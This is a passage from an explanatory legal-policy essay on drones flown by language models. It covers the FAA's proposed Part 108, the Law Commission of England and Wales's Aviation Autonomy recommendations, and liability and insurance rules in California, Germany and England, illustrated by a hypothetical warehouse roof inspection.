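Part 108's concept of "operational intent" could help with this. It describes the airspace a flight will use as one or more three-dimensional blocks with start and end times. The drone's system would monitor in real time whether the drone was staying inside them. If the block covered the warehouse but not the neighbour's yard, the model could perhaps choose its own order for inspecting the roof, while other software checked that the drone stayed inside the block. This would give the model more freedom than the docked-drone waivers, which require a pilot to plan the waypoints first.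 The blocks would still have to be correct, and a warning would need to come early enough for the drone to stop.

Under Part 108, a language model would be easiest to use on the ground. The FAA expects some companies to have staff who plan flight paths and emergency procedures, and a model could draft routes for them to check. The accepted drone would then fly the approved route with its usual software.

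Accredited educational institutions could also apply for a flight-test permit, which needs no airworthiness acceptance. A university could use one to test a drone flown by a language model beyond visual line of sight, but according to Pilot Institute, the flights would have to stay more than a mile from any group of ten or more people.

### The argument over removing the certificated pilot

The FAA's main reason for dropping the certificate is that pilots do less than they used to. It wrote that the industry already relies on technology rather than human intervention to keep these flights safe, partly because nobody is on board to take control. This fairly describes a delivery drone on a fixed route, but it is less convincing as a reason to remove the remote pilot, who was never on board and whose job was to intervene from the ground.

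The agency made a better argument when it pointed out that the Part 107 certificate requires a knowledge test but no test of flying skill. A person can pass without ever having supervised an automated drone, let alone one commanded by a language model. But the same argument could equally support a new certificate that tests whether the holder can handle alarms, delays and several drones at once. The proposal leaves that training to the company, which saves money by keeping it short.

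Supporters of the change can point to unfairness in the present system. DRONELIFE (2025) notes that under Part 107, one person had to hold the waiver for a company's operations and take on the associated responsibility and liability. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the change as a move from individual certification to organisational accountability. This would place more responsibility on the company, which buys the drones, picks the software and decides how many people to employ. It would also increase the possible fines, because the FAA can fine a large company far more per violation than a certificated pilot.

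Companies might treat fines as a business cost, whereas a pilot who loses a certificate can lose a career. The FAA would have no certificate to take from a careless coordinator, who could leave one company and start at another. The Transportation Security Administration would vet supervisors and coordinators, but its security checks, which could include fingerprints and criminal records, wouldn't show that someone ignores alarms. A simple register of coordinators that lists any serious safety findings against them would close some of this gap without bringing back the full pilot's certificate.

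Counts of the public comments range from nearly 3,100 in Huber's *Part 108* (2025) to 1,025,014 in the Federal Register's record. Many drone companies wanted routine flights beyond visual line of sight but objected to the limits on human control. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators warned against the prohibition on manual control. The software company Aloft told the FAA that most such flights today combine automation with human control, under thousands of waivers. It rejected the idea that pilot intervention is merely a fallback.

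The FAA would answer that a rule for large fleets can't depend on a skilled person rescuing each drone by hand. That is right when 25 drones are in the air. Aloft's objection is stronger for a single drone inspecting a complicated site, where a person who knows the place may notice a mistake that the software doesn't detect. A fixed ban on manual control treats these two operations too much alike. The FAA could allow a manual backup where the manufacturer shows that it improves safety, and still require the drone to fly safely without it.

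Pilots of crewed aircraft have objected to the proposed change to right-of-way rules. At low altitude, a helicopter or aeroplane that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a Part 108 drone. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". According to Pilot Institute, the pilots' associations AOPA and EAA and several labour groups oppose the right-of-way change.

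This dispute is also partly about accountability. After the Staten Island collision, investigators faulted the drone pilot for failing to see and avoid the helicopter. Under the proposed right-of-way rule, a crewed pilot without a broadcasting device could be at fault instead, although a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit. The FAA can reply that drones would still yield to every aircraft that broadcasts its position, and to all aircraft that are arriving at or leaving airports, in the busiest airspace, or over the most crowded areas. That helps pilots who can fit the device, but not one whose device has just failed. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026, and Ryan notes that a later report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

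Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises the requirement for "adequate communications coverage" as vague because it sets no technical or operational threshold. If the company is to be accountable for adequate coverage, it and the FAA should be able to tell before an accident whether the coverage is adequate. A fixed number may be wrong for a new kind of drone, which is a reasonable defence of the performance-based approach, but the industry standards could supply a threshold for each type of operation.

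The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and existing operators also want a way to keep the permissions they have. DLA Piper reports that drone associations asked for a streamlined route for companies with good safety records. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes a substantial gap between the flights the FAA has already approved and those the new rule would permit. The change would reduce repetition. For example, Pilot Institute says a pipeline company's 20 separate waivers might become one certificate. But a company with a proven manual backup may still find that certificate less useful than its old waivers.

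### The roof inspection from across town

Suppose the inspection firm keeps a drone in a box at the warehouse, and an employee supervises it on a screen from an office across town. A language model chooses the order in which the drone photographs parts of the roof. The neighbour is in the yard next door.

The firm could use only a drone whose manufacturer had declared that it complied with the rule. For a home-built drone, the firm might have to become the manufacturer and make that declaration itself. Pilot Institute reports that a DJI drone would not qualify, because the FAA would accept drones only from the United States and countries with a suitable agreement. Connecting a language model to a drone that did qualify would be risky unless the manufacturer's declaration covered the change.

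The authorisation the firm needs would depend on where it flies. According to Pilot Institute's summary, an aerial survey permit would be enough in places up to Category 3, which covers areas within a mile of a group of 25 or more people. If 100 or more people gathered within half a mile, as they easily could near a large warehouse, the site would be in Category 4 and the firm would need a certificate. Some inspections within 50 feet of power lines, bridges or similar infrastructure would have lighter requirements, but these would not cover an ordinary warehouse.

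Flying over the neighbour might not in itself be a violation. Part 108 would allow flights over people, with restrictions that depend on population density, but not over large open-air gatherings. The FAA would look more closely at whether the drone left its approved area and whether the firm had followed the drone's operating limits. A company could lawfully fly over someone where a Part 107 pilot could not, because the drone's testing is supposed to offset the added risk.

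If the drone injured the neighbour, the operator would have to report the accident and would be the first to answer to the FAA. Others might have to answer as well, depending on the cause:

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer to the FAA |
|---|---|
| The firm drew the flight area around the neighbour's yard | The firm, and the supervisor as final authority |
| The firm gave the coordinator more drones than the manual allows | The firm and the supervisor |
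| The coordinator ignored an alarm | The firm, and perhaps the coordinator |
| The drone did not obey the "land" button | The manufacturer if the design failed to meet its declaration, and the firm for the flight |
| The firm added a language model that the declaration did not cover | The firm |
| A supplier replaced the approved model without notice | The firm, and the manufacturer if it had built the model into the drone |

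The company that supplied the model would probably not be accountable to the FAA unless it was also the drone's manufacturer or operator. Part 146, a separate set of rules in the same proposal, would regulate some outside software companies, called automated data service providers, but these companies would mainly help keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. A general chatbot that picks the next section of roof does not obviously belong in that group.

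The employee across town would be better off than a Part 107 pilot with only a chat window, because the law would no longer treat the employee as having final authority over a drone they can't control. The supervisor would have that authority, perhaps without having watched the flight. The FAA should therefore ask what the supervisor knew about the model and whether they had the power to stop the firm from using it.

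## The Law Commission of England and Wales on remote pilots and autonomous flight

The Law Commission has advised the British government to keep the pilot for flights that software largely controls, whereas the FAA's proposed Part 108 would remove the certificated pilot. The Commission is an independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. Its advice followed a three-year review that the Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, had requested.

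The final report is 364 pages long, according to New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones*, and makes 38 recommendations. The impact assessment for *Aviation Autonomy* records 53 responses to the Commission's 2024 consultation on drones and small passenger aircraft, and 23 to its 2025 consultation on traffic management for drones.

The Law Commission published its report on 20 May 2026. The official summary gives that date in one place and 14 April in another, but the Commission's project page for *Aviation Autonomy* also gives 20 May, and New Law Journal reported in late May that the report had come out the week before. The government's deadlines run from publication. Its interim response was due by about 20 November 2026, and its full response, which must state which recommendations it will accept, reject or modify, is due by about 20 May 2027. The recommendations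 do not change the law by themselves, so British firms still have to follow the regulations that Britain inherited from the EU.

### One test for who is a pilot

Recommendation 1 is to keep the inherited definition, under which anyone who monitors an automatic flight and can intervene in it is a remote pilot. Most respondents on this point agreed. In the summary of *Aviation Autonomy*, the Commission acknowledges that this sets a low threshold for being a pilot and a high one for autonomous flight.

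In its 2024 consultation paper for *Aviation Autonomy*, the Commission found nothing in the definition to suggest that monitoring must be "continual, or active". It accepted that calling such a person a pilot might mislead the public, but thought the advantages outweighed that risk.

The main advantage is that someone is accountable for every flight, either a human with the pilot's duties or, if there is no pilot, the operator. Nobody has to decide how capable the software is, which is useful with a language model because British law does not define "highly automated" aviation, as the Law Commission (2024) notes in the overview of its first consultation.

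The Commission also considered the six-level scale that JARUS, the international group of aviation authorities, uses to describe automation. The scale runs from manual operation to full automation, but its levels apply to separate functions, so one drone could navigate at one level and avoid collisions at another. The law has to classify the aircraft as a whole, because the pilot's duties cover the whole flight.

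### Why the Commission rejected a "flight supervisor"

Some companies and regulators expect a new job to develop, in which one person oversees many aircraft and rarely touches the controls. The 2024 paper discusses versions of this idea from the FAA and from Boeing and the air-taxi company Wisk. The Commission concluded that such a person is a remote pilot, because they can override the system even if they seldom do. It decided against creating a separate legal role of "flight supervisor" for four reasons:

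- It would be hard to tell a supervisor from a remote pilot. The difference would probably be the degree of control, and any dividing point would be arbitrary.
- The term "remote pilot" is consistent with existing drone regulations and with the Chicago Convention, the treaty on which international aviation law rests.
- The existing role is sufficient, so a new one is unnecessary.
- It is too early to define the new role for every kind of flight, and doing so would need more evidence and practical experience.

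The best of these reasons is that the line is hard to draw. Part 108's flight coordinator would watch an automated flight and intervene with simple commands, but a Part 107 pilot can already do the same. Consistency with the treaty also benefits firms that fly in several countries.

The argument that the existing role is sufficient is weaker. Critics could reply that someone watching a dozen drones needs different training and duties from someone flying one, and the Commission assumes they are wrong. The lack of evidence is a reason to postpone the decision. In the meantime, the CAA could keep the title of remote pilot and require extra training for people who mostly supervise.

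### A pilot who can intervene but not in time

If the person at the warehouse types "stop" and the drone obeys 15 seconds later, after crossing the neighbour's yard, it is unclear whether that person was "able to intervene".

The Law Commission writes in the summary of *Aviation Autonomy* that "any remote intervention by a responsible person" during the flight makes that person a remote pilot. Read literally, this includes a stop command that arrives too late to help.

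The JARUS scale supports the opposite answer. At its highest level, a human cannot intervene in real time, because the designers have excluded it or because of "practical limitations". A 15-second delay beside an occupied yard is a practical limitation. The British definition also depends on what the person is able to do, whereas Canada's depends on whether the system's design allows a pilot to intervene. A slow chat window would probably pass the Canadian test, but a British court would have more room to consider whether the window worked in practice.

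The regulations also define an autonomous operation as one in which "the remote pilot" cannot intervene. This is circular, because a person who cannot intervene in an automatic flight does not meet the definition of a remote pilot.

A person should, however, count as "able to intervene" even when there is too little time to prevent an accident, just as the pilot of a crewed aircraft is still the pilot when there is no time to avoid a bird. If the test required the ability to prevent the accident, the person with the radio would be a pilot while the drone was at the far end of the roof, but not when it was near the fence, two seconds from the yard. A careless pilot could then fly too close and argue that the flight had become autonomous just before the collision.

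On a more workable reading, the test would be whether the person has a control that promptly changes the drone's course without relying on the model. A radio passes, as does a "land" button connected directly to the tool server, but a chat window does not, because every order sent through it depends on the model. Flying too close to the neighbour would then breach the pilot's or operator's duties but would not change who the pilot was.

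Even on this reading, someone can be a remote pilot and still fail most of the five tests of a nominal pilot. The low threshold therefore gives firms an incentive to name an employee who can barely intervene. The firm can then present the flight as remotely piloted, avoid applying to run an autonomous operation, and leave the employee with the pilot's duties. The Commission warns in the impact assessment for *Aviation Autonomy* that, without a modern framework, operators may under-invest in safety and leave people on the ground to bear the risk. The CAA could reduce the problem by asking applicants to measure how long a drone takes to respond to the pilot, and by setting a maximum time in the authorisation.

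The CAA's approach to enforcement offers a nominal pilot some protection. In its response to the second consultation for *Aviation Autonomy*, the CAA wrote that it puts "just culture" ahead of enforcement where appropriate. Just culture means that people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. The CAA added that this will need attention as automation changes people's roles and responsibilities. The CAA might spare a nominal pilot a penalty, but the pilot would still have duties they could not perform.

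### Several drones under one pilot

In the open category, CAA guidance allows a remote pilot to operate only one drone at a time. Outside that category, the Commission found no specific law against piloting several at once, which leaves some doubt about whether one person can legally be the pilot of them all. Recommendation 5 is that, if the CAA authorises such operations, the regulations should state that one remote pilot can be the pilot of several aircraft at once. The Commission hopes that greater certainty will encourage trials, which could supply the evidence for detailed safety rules.

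More consultees wanted an upper limit on the number of drones than did not, but most of those who did want one did not ask for a fixed number, according to the report passage quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. The Commission decided that a fixed limit in legislation could be arbitrary and hold back innovation. It wants the CAA to set the number in each authorisation and publish guidance once it has enough experience.

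This is sensible, because 30 drones over a fenced power station may need less attention than four over a town. But the words "at any time" remain a problem, because a pilot who is busy with one drone may not be able to change another's course. Today, that pilot could at least argue that the law is unclear about who was piloting the neglected drone. Recommendation 5 would remove that argument, so the authorisation should also require the operator to show that the pilot has time to respond.

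### Switching between piloted and autonomous flight

A drone might also need a pilot for only part of its flight. For example, a language model could fly it across an empty industrial estate with nobody able to intervene, then call a pilot when it reached the warehouse. The regulations don't cover a change like this during a flight, and the Commission noted in 2024 that the definition of an autonomous operation seems to apply to a whole operation rather than one phase of it.

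The Commission found that the industry and its regulators had hardly discussed the issue. It did not recommend allowing these changes, because it lacked evidence on how to make them safe and the human factors were outside its expertise. Recommendation 6 applies only if the government decides to permit them. The regulations would then need amending, and supplementary frameworks would have to set out the conditions for a transfer and who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

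The period "during" the transfer is likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose the model asks for help 10 seconds before the drone reaches the neighbour's yard, but the pilot needs 15 seconds to look at the screen, understand the situation and take control. If responsibility passed when the model asked for help, the pilot would be responsible for an accident they could not prevent. The operator should remain responsible until the pilot confirms that they have control, and the drone should hover or land safely if nobody does. Because the operator chooses how much warning the system gives, this rule would also encourage the operator to allow enough time.

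### Flights with no pilot able to intervene

For an autonomous operation in the specific category, the operator currently has to allocate the remote pilot's tasks. The Commission thinks it would be difficult to give some of these to any particular person when nobody can intervene. Recommendation 25 would instead require the operator to use a drone that can perform them:

| What the drone must be able to do | What this could mean at the warehouse |
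|---|---|
| Comply with the limits and conditions of the authorisation | Stay within the approved height and area |
| Avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and stop the flight if it may endanger others | Detect a low helicopter, and notice the neighbour in the yard |
| Comply with restrictions in designated zones or airspace | Respect a restriction that began that morning |
| Follow the operator's procedures | Return when the battery reaches the firm's chosen limit |
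| Keep away from emergency work unless the emergency services permit the flight | Leave if firefighters arrive next door |

This is more realistic than giving an employee a duty to stop a flight without the means to do so. It is also demanding, because the drone would have to detect aircraft and people and act on what it found. A language model that only reads a map and sends waypoints would not be enough.

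Because of the word "can" in Recommendation 25, the operator's duty would be to use a drone capable of discontinuing a dangerous flight, whereas a human pilot has a duty to discontinue it. If a drone had stopped correctly in thousands of tests but failed once at the warehouse, the operator might argue that it had complied. The government could address this by also making the operator responsible for the safety of each flight. That is close to the Commission's general view, but the Commission did not formally recommend it because too much about autonomous flight is still uncertain.

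The capability requirement at least corrects a weakness in the definition of autonomous operation. A drone flight counts as autonomous if no pilot can intervene, however badly the drone flies, whereas the automated vehicles legislation before Parliament in 2024 treated a car as self-driving only if it could travel autonomously in a safe and legal way. Without something like Recommendation 25, a firm could create an autonomous operation by connecting an unreliable model to a drone and leaving out the pilot's radio link, although it would still need an authorisation to fly lawfully.

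D-RisQ, a company that responded to the 2025 consultation, went further. It argued that an autonomous aircraft's safety must depend on a real-time capability on board, since any system on the ground will eventually lose power. Otherwise, it said, investigators would struggle to decide what was at fault after an accident. The company was objecting to ground-based traffic management, but its argument applies equally to a language model in a data centre. A hosted model could still choose the next part of the roof to photograph, as long as the drone could stop safely without it.

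The operator would remain legally responsible for the pre-flight checks, but could use employees, ground staff or technology to carry them out. For passenger flights, the Commission discusses a "flight supervisor" who could not intervene in the flight but might be responsible for matters such as safety briefings and seat belts. This role differs from that of the supervisor of an automatic flight, who can intervene and is therefore a pilot. The Commission would prefer the operator to have overall legal responsibility and to delegate practical tasks if it wishes.

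The 2024 paper suggested that some autonomous flights might be safe enough for the open category, but the Commission has now decided against recommending this. Since April 2025, the British version of the SORA risk assessment has made it easier to get authorisation in the specific category. A separate CAA policy simplifies the assessment of air risk in "atypical" environments, where crewed aircraft are unlikely to fly. The CAA still has to decide whether that policy covers autonomous operations. Even if it does, it would not reduce the danger to people on the ground.

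The Commission expects autonomous flight only in the longer term, and does not expect approvals for the most advanced AI for at least a decade. It may be right about approvals, but a flight can count as autonomous in law without being approved. Anyone who used a setup like Gorpynich's outdoors, with no separate human control, could be running an autonomous operation today without realising it.

### Crimes involving a machine's output

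British criminal law can also reach people other than the remote pilot. Article 241 of the Air Navigation Order 2016 forbids anyone to recklessly or negligently "cause or permit" an aircraft to endanger a person or property. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The article applies to drones, so prosecutors could use it against a manager who ordered a dangerous flight, even if someone else was the remote pilot. They would still have to prove that the manager was negligent or reckless, and a bad command from the model would not prove that by itself.

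The Commission comes closest to discussing a language model's own words when it considers the aviation security offence of communicating false information that endangers an aircraft in flight. Recommendation 35 would make clear that the offence covers someone who intentionally deploys an automated system to send such information, even if that person did not devise the exact content. Liability would depend on the intention behind deploying the system, so the warehouse pilot would not commit the offence if the model sent false information by mistake, but a saboteur could not escape liability by arguing that a machine wrote the message.

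The current hijacking offence has a similar gap. It requires the hijacker to be on board and to use force or threats, which makes little sense for a drone. Recommendation 32 would extend it to people who seize an aircraft remotely by technological means. This could cover an intruder who took control of the inspection drone by feeding false instructions to its language model, though the firm might still have to explain to the CAA why its system had accepted them.

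### The warehouse inspection in Britain

If the pilot has a working radio, the flight is remotely piloted, and Recommendation 1 would not change that. The pilot and the firm share the duties much as they do under the European rules. If the firm needed an authorisation, it might be able to use a template risk assessment instead of writing its own. In 2024 the CAA offered one for drones under 25 kilograms flying within the pilot's sight and less than 150 metres from residential, commercial or industrial areas. It approved 4,267 applications under this template in 2021.

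The language model could complicate the application. CAA guidance from December 2022, which the Commission quotes in the 2024 paper, required all drone systems to "perform deterministically", meaning that a pre-designed process had to determine the response to any set of inputs. A language model can respond differently to the same request. The firm could argue that the autopilot and the geofence behave predictably and that the model only supplies requests, as a human would. Before flying, the firm should ask the CAA whether the guidance still applies and whether the agency accepts that argument.

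Because the employee has only a chat window, they should not count as a remote pilot, and the firm should need an authorisation for an autonomous operation. Under Recommendation 25, the firm would also need a drone that could detect the neighbour and stop without human help. A geofence alone, drawn around the wrong yard, would not meet that standard. The employee would not have the pilot's duties but could still face prosecution under Article 241 for negligently starting a dangerous flight. The drone's owner could owe the neighbour damages even if not at fault.

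Recommendation 26 would require a flight data recorder for the chat-window flight because it is autonomous. The Commission makes no equivalent recommendation for remotely piloted drones, so the flight with the radio would not need one. The government should extend the requirement to drones that a language model commands under a human pilot. When a pilot has a radio, the firm can blame the pilot for reacting slowly, and the pilot can reply that there was no time. A record of the model's commands, the pilot's inputs and the drone's movements would help settle that dispute.

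## Liability and insurance when a model-flown drone injures someone

An injured neighbour's claim in California could depend on a recording that shows whether the pilot had time to react. The recording matters less in Germany or England, because the law there can make the inspection firm pay even if nobody was careless.

Suppose the warehouse drone flies into the yard and a propeller cuts a tendon in the neighbour's hand. The inspection firm owns the drone, the firm's employee was holding the radio, and the language model chose the waypoint. The neighbour claims 200,000 in local currency: 50,000 for treatment, 30,000 for lost earnings, and 120,000 for pain and lasting damage to the hand. Courts in the three places would value this injury differently, and public health systems in Germany and England would pay for much of the treatment. The sums are kept the same here only to compare the rules.

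### California: proving that someone was careless

The neighbour can sue the pilot, the firm, the drone's maker, the author of the tool server and the company that supplies the model. The pilot and the firm are the easiest to hold liable. Employers in California are generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the neighbour can recover damages from the firm by proving that the pilot was careless.

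A breach of Part 107 helps to prove carelessness. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that someone was careless if they broke a law or regulation, the breach caused the injury, and the rule was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. The ban on flying over people fits these conditions well. A pilot's failure to report the accident on time would not help an injured neighbour's case, because the delay could not have caused the injury.

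The pilot can rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done. A pilot who took every reasonable precaution could therefore owe the neighbour nothing, but the FAA might still find that they breached the duty to ensure compliance.

The neighbour may do better by proving the firm's own negligence. The firm chose the model, set the speed limit and drew the geofence, and its files should record how it made those choices. If an employee drew the geofence around the wrong yard, the neighbour would need to prove little about the language model.

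The firm might reply that the model acted by itself. California's AB 316 has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. Under its text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence may not assert that it autonomously caused the harm. The pilot and the firm both used the model, and its supplier developed it, so none of them can raise the defence. The author of the tool server might fall outside the law if the server contains no AI, but blaming the model would be a weak defence to a claim that the server's own geofence failed.

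The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant successfully using the argument that the law rules out. It cited one failed attempt, in Canada, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

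Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls AB 316 a simple but powerful guardrail. The law firm Baker Botts describes the law's prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which more accurately describes what it would do for the neighbour. AB 316 does not impose liability without fault. The neighbour still has to prove every part of the case, and the firm being sued can still present evidence on causation, on whether it could have foreseen the accident, and on the fault of others.

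TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI behaved. The legislature amended it in September 2025 to make clear which defences remain, but the barred argument is still close to a permitted one. The firm may not argue that the model caused the injury on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen this waypoint, because the model had completed 300 inspections without a mistake. A jury could find the second argument persuasive for much the same reason that the legislature banned the first. The best reply is that the firm only had to foresee that a language model sometimes sends a wrong waypoint, and keep the drone slow enough or far enough away for the pilot to stop it.

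The neighbour could also claim that a product was defective, which does not require proof of carelessness. California courts have long allowed bystanders to make such claims. The drone's maker has a good defence if its aircraft flew exactly where the software told it to. The claim against the model's supplier depends on whether a hosted language model counts as a product, which is unclear. The neighbour could rely on *Fluor v. Jeppesen*, a 1985 case in which a California appeal court treated a mass-produced aeronautical chart as a product. A wrong waypoint resembles a wrong chart. The supplier could answer that every pilot bought the same chart, whereas the model wrote this waypoint in response to one customer's prompt.

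### Dividing the $200,000

Under California law, any liable defendant may have to pay all of the economic loss, here $80,000, but only its own share of the $120,000 for pain and lasting harm. Suppose the jury puts 70% of the fault on the firm and its pilot, and 30% on the model's supplier. If the firm has no insurance and no money, the neighbour can collect $116,000 from the supplier ($80,000 plus 30% of $120,000) and loses the other $84,000.

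The firm can't assign a share of the fault to the model itself, which would leave the neighbour with nobody to collect that share from. AB 316 lets a defendant point to the fault of another "person or entity", which presumably means someone the law can hold liable. The firm can therefore ask the jury to assign 30% of the fault to the company that supplied the model, but it has to show what that company did wrong.

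### Germany: the keeper pays without fault

Section 33 of Germany's Aviation Act makes the keeper of an aircraft pay if an accident during its operation injures someone. The keeper is whoever controls the aircraft's use and uses it on their own account, so here that is the firm. The neighbour has to prove the injury and the loss, and that the firm's drone caused them. The claim does not depend on the pilot's reaction time or the model's messages.

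The Act caps the keeper's strict liability at a lump sum of €600,000 per injured person, more than the €200,000 claimed here. If a worse injury led to damages above the cap, the neighbour could seek the excess by proving fault under general civil law. The neighbour could also sue the employee for negligence, but has little reason to because the firm must pay anyway.

Someone who uses the drone without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place. If the keeper's own fault made that use possible, both are liable. This rule could apply to an intruder who feeds the model false instructions, although a court would have to decide whether redirecting a flight that the firm had launched counts as using the drone. A firm that left its tool server open to anyone on the internet would probably remain liable too.

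### The new European rules on defective products

Once the firm or its insurer has paid, it will want to know whether someone else should bear the cost. The neighbour may also prefer to sue a large AI company directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes both kinds of claim easier by creating liability without fault for defective products, expressly including software.

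The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to a correction from May 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed the national version in October, the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. The German law applies to products marketed from 9 December (McDermott, *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*).

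Because of the starting date, different laws could apply to the drone and the model in the neighbour's case. If the firm bought the drone in 2025 and connected it to a model released in 2027, the old law would cover the drone and the new one would probably cover the model. The supplier might argue that the 2027 release was only an update to an older product. The firm should record which model version flew each inspection, because the version may determine which law applies.

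Several of the possible defendants, perhaps including the inspection firm, could count as manufacturers. The directive's definition covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, such as a firm that builds its own drone and flies it commercially. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Connecting a language model to a bought drone could be such a modification if the drone's maker had not foreseen it and it increased the danger. Being a manufacturer would make little difference to the €200,000 claim, because the firm already has to pay as keeper. It could matter much more after a catastrophic injury, because the directive does not allow national law to limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

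A laboratory that gave away its tool server as open-source software, outside any commercial activity, would not be liable under the directive, but a company that sold the same server would be. If a drone maker built the free server into its product, the maker would be liable for the server's defects.

The liability of the model's supplier is the hardest to determine. Leloudas and Bulut point out in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK* that software accessed through the cloud is a product under the new rules. The supplier can therefore be its manufacturer. But the neighbour must still show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider how the supplier presented the model, how people could foreseeably use it, and what other products they would connect it to.

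The supplier would probably argue that it sold a general assistant and never promised that it could fly aircraft. That argument is reasonable if the supplier's instructions warn against such uses, but weaker if it advertises the model for robots. Anthropic has published drone tests of its own models, so it could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the use. But a supplier can foresee that customers will connect its model to a drone without promising that every waypoint will be right, and a court might decide that those customers should expect to need a geofence. A claim against the supplier would be strongest if it sold the model for flight and left out a safeguard that its competitors included.

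### Proving that a language model was defective

The neighbour cannot inspect the model and may not know which company supplied it. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can ask the court to protect its trade secrets, but if it fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

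The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The supplier can try to rebut these presumptions. They help the neighbour considerably, but the neighbour still needs some evidence that the model, rather than the prompt or the fence, was the likely cause. The firm's audit log and chat records would be the natural place to look for that evidence.

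An expert could then measure how often the model makes the mistake by giving it the same instructions many times. Leloudas and Bulut doubt that experts can reliably judge whether an algorithm is defective if it gives different answers to the same data, and one rerun would prove very little. More runs would give stronger evidence. If the model sends the drone into the yard in 3 of 100 runs and a competing model never does, the difference could easily be chance. If it does so in 30 of 1,000 runs and the competing model never does in 1,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The court would still have to decide what error rate makes the model defective.

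Such a test requires the version of the model that flew the drone. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include a model the supplier has withdrawn or messages it has deleted. The neighbour's lawyer should therefore ask the firm and the supplier to preserve the model and the messages as soon as possible. The neighbour has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This protects a neighbour who learns only later that a language model was involved, but the evidence may be gone before the time to sue runs out.

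A slow reaction by the pilot would not reduce what a liable supplier owes the neighbour. The directive makes liable companies responsible for the whole loss even when someone else's act contributed to it. If a German court found the supplier liable, the neighbour could collect all €200,000 from it, compared with $116,000 in the Californian example. The supplier could then seek a contribution from others under national law.

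If the supplier is outside the European Union, the neighbour may be able to sue the product's importer or the supplier's authorised representative in Europe. This works well for a drone shipped into the Union. But it may be hard to find an importer for a model that the firm uses over the internet from a server outside the Union. The neighbour would then have to sue the supplier's European representative, if it has one, or the supplier itself.

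Nobody yet knows how generously courts will read these rules. Nicolas expects that courts will have to decide when a software error entitles someone to compensation.

### England: the owner pays, whatever went wrong

English law is even simpler for the neighbour. *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982) makes an aircraft's owner pay for damage to people or property on the ground "without proof of negligence or intention or other cause of action". The neighbour needs to show that the firm owned the drone and that it caused the injury while flying, taking off or landing.

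According to Leloudas and Bulut, this liability has no upper limit and covers psychiatric injury alone, so a neighbour whom the drone narrowly missed might also have a claim. The owner has almost no defences and remains liable even after a terrorist attack or a cyberattack. English law is therefore harsher than German law on a firm whose model has followed an intruder's instructions. The exception is for damage that the injured person's own negligence caused or contributed to, which might apply to a neighbour who tried to knock the drone down.

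If the firm had hired the drone for a week, the hire company, as owner, would be liable for a flight it knew nothing about. For a hire of more than 14 days, the firm is liable instead, as long as the hire company supplies none of the crew. A hire company should therefore ask whether its customer plans to connect a language model to the drone, even for a weekend hire.

Section 76 also lets the owner recover the money from someone else who is legally liable for the damage, but only if the owner's liability rests on section 76 alone. If the firm was itself negligent, perhaps because it drew the fence badly, it would have to rely on the general law for a contribution. If it was blameless, it still needs to show that the model's supplier was legally liable, and the supplier's contract may limit or bar recovery.

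Leloudas and Bulut object that this system lets the maker of a defective drone or program leave the cost with an owner who didn't understand the defect and couldn't prevent it. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* concludes that strict liability will continue to work effectively for drones. Both can be right, because the Commission is mainly describing whether the victim gets paid, while Leloudas and Bulut are asking who should ultimately bear the loss. The owner is the better person to pay first because the neighbour can identify the owner more easily than a program's developer, and because the owner decided to fly beside the yard. Neither reason justifies protecting a supplier from repaying its share.

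Their figures support a review of product liability, though less strongly than they suggest. Of the 54 drone incidents that Britain's air accident investigators recorded in 2024, 14 involved a failed system or component and 12 a lost data link, or 48% in total. Another 24 involved a loss of control in flight, which covers both technical faults and human errors. A pilot can also lose the link by flying too far away, so the figures don't show that product faults caused most of the accidents. Either kind of accident could cause serious injury. The investigators estimated that a 1.4-kilogram drone could kill someone after falling 8 metres.

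### Whether an English court would call the model a product

The neighbour can also claim against a manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act requires no proof of fault, but it was written for physical goods and electricity. A drone supplied with faulty firmware is clearly a product, but Leloudas and Bulut find no English ruling on whether the Act covers software supplied separately.

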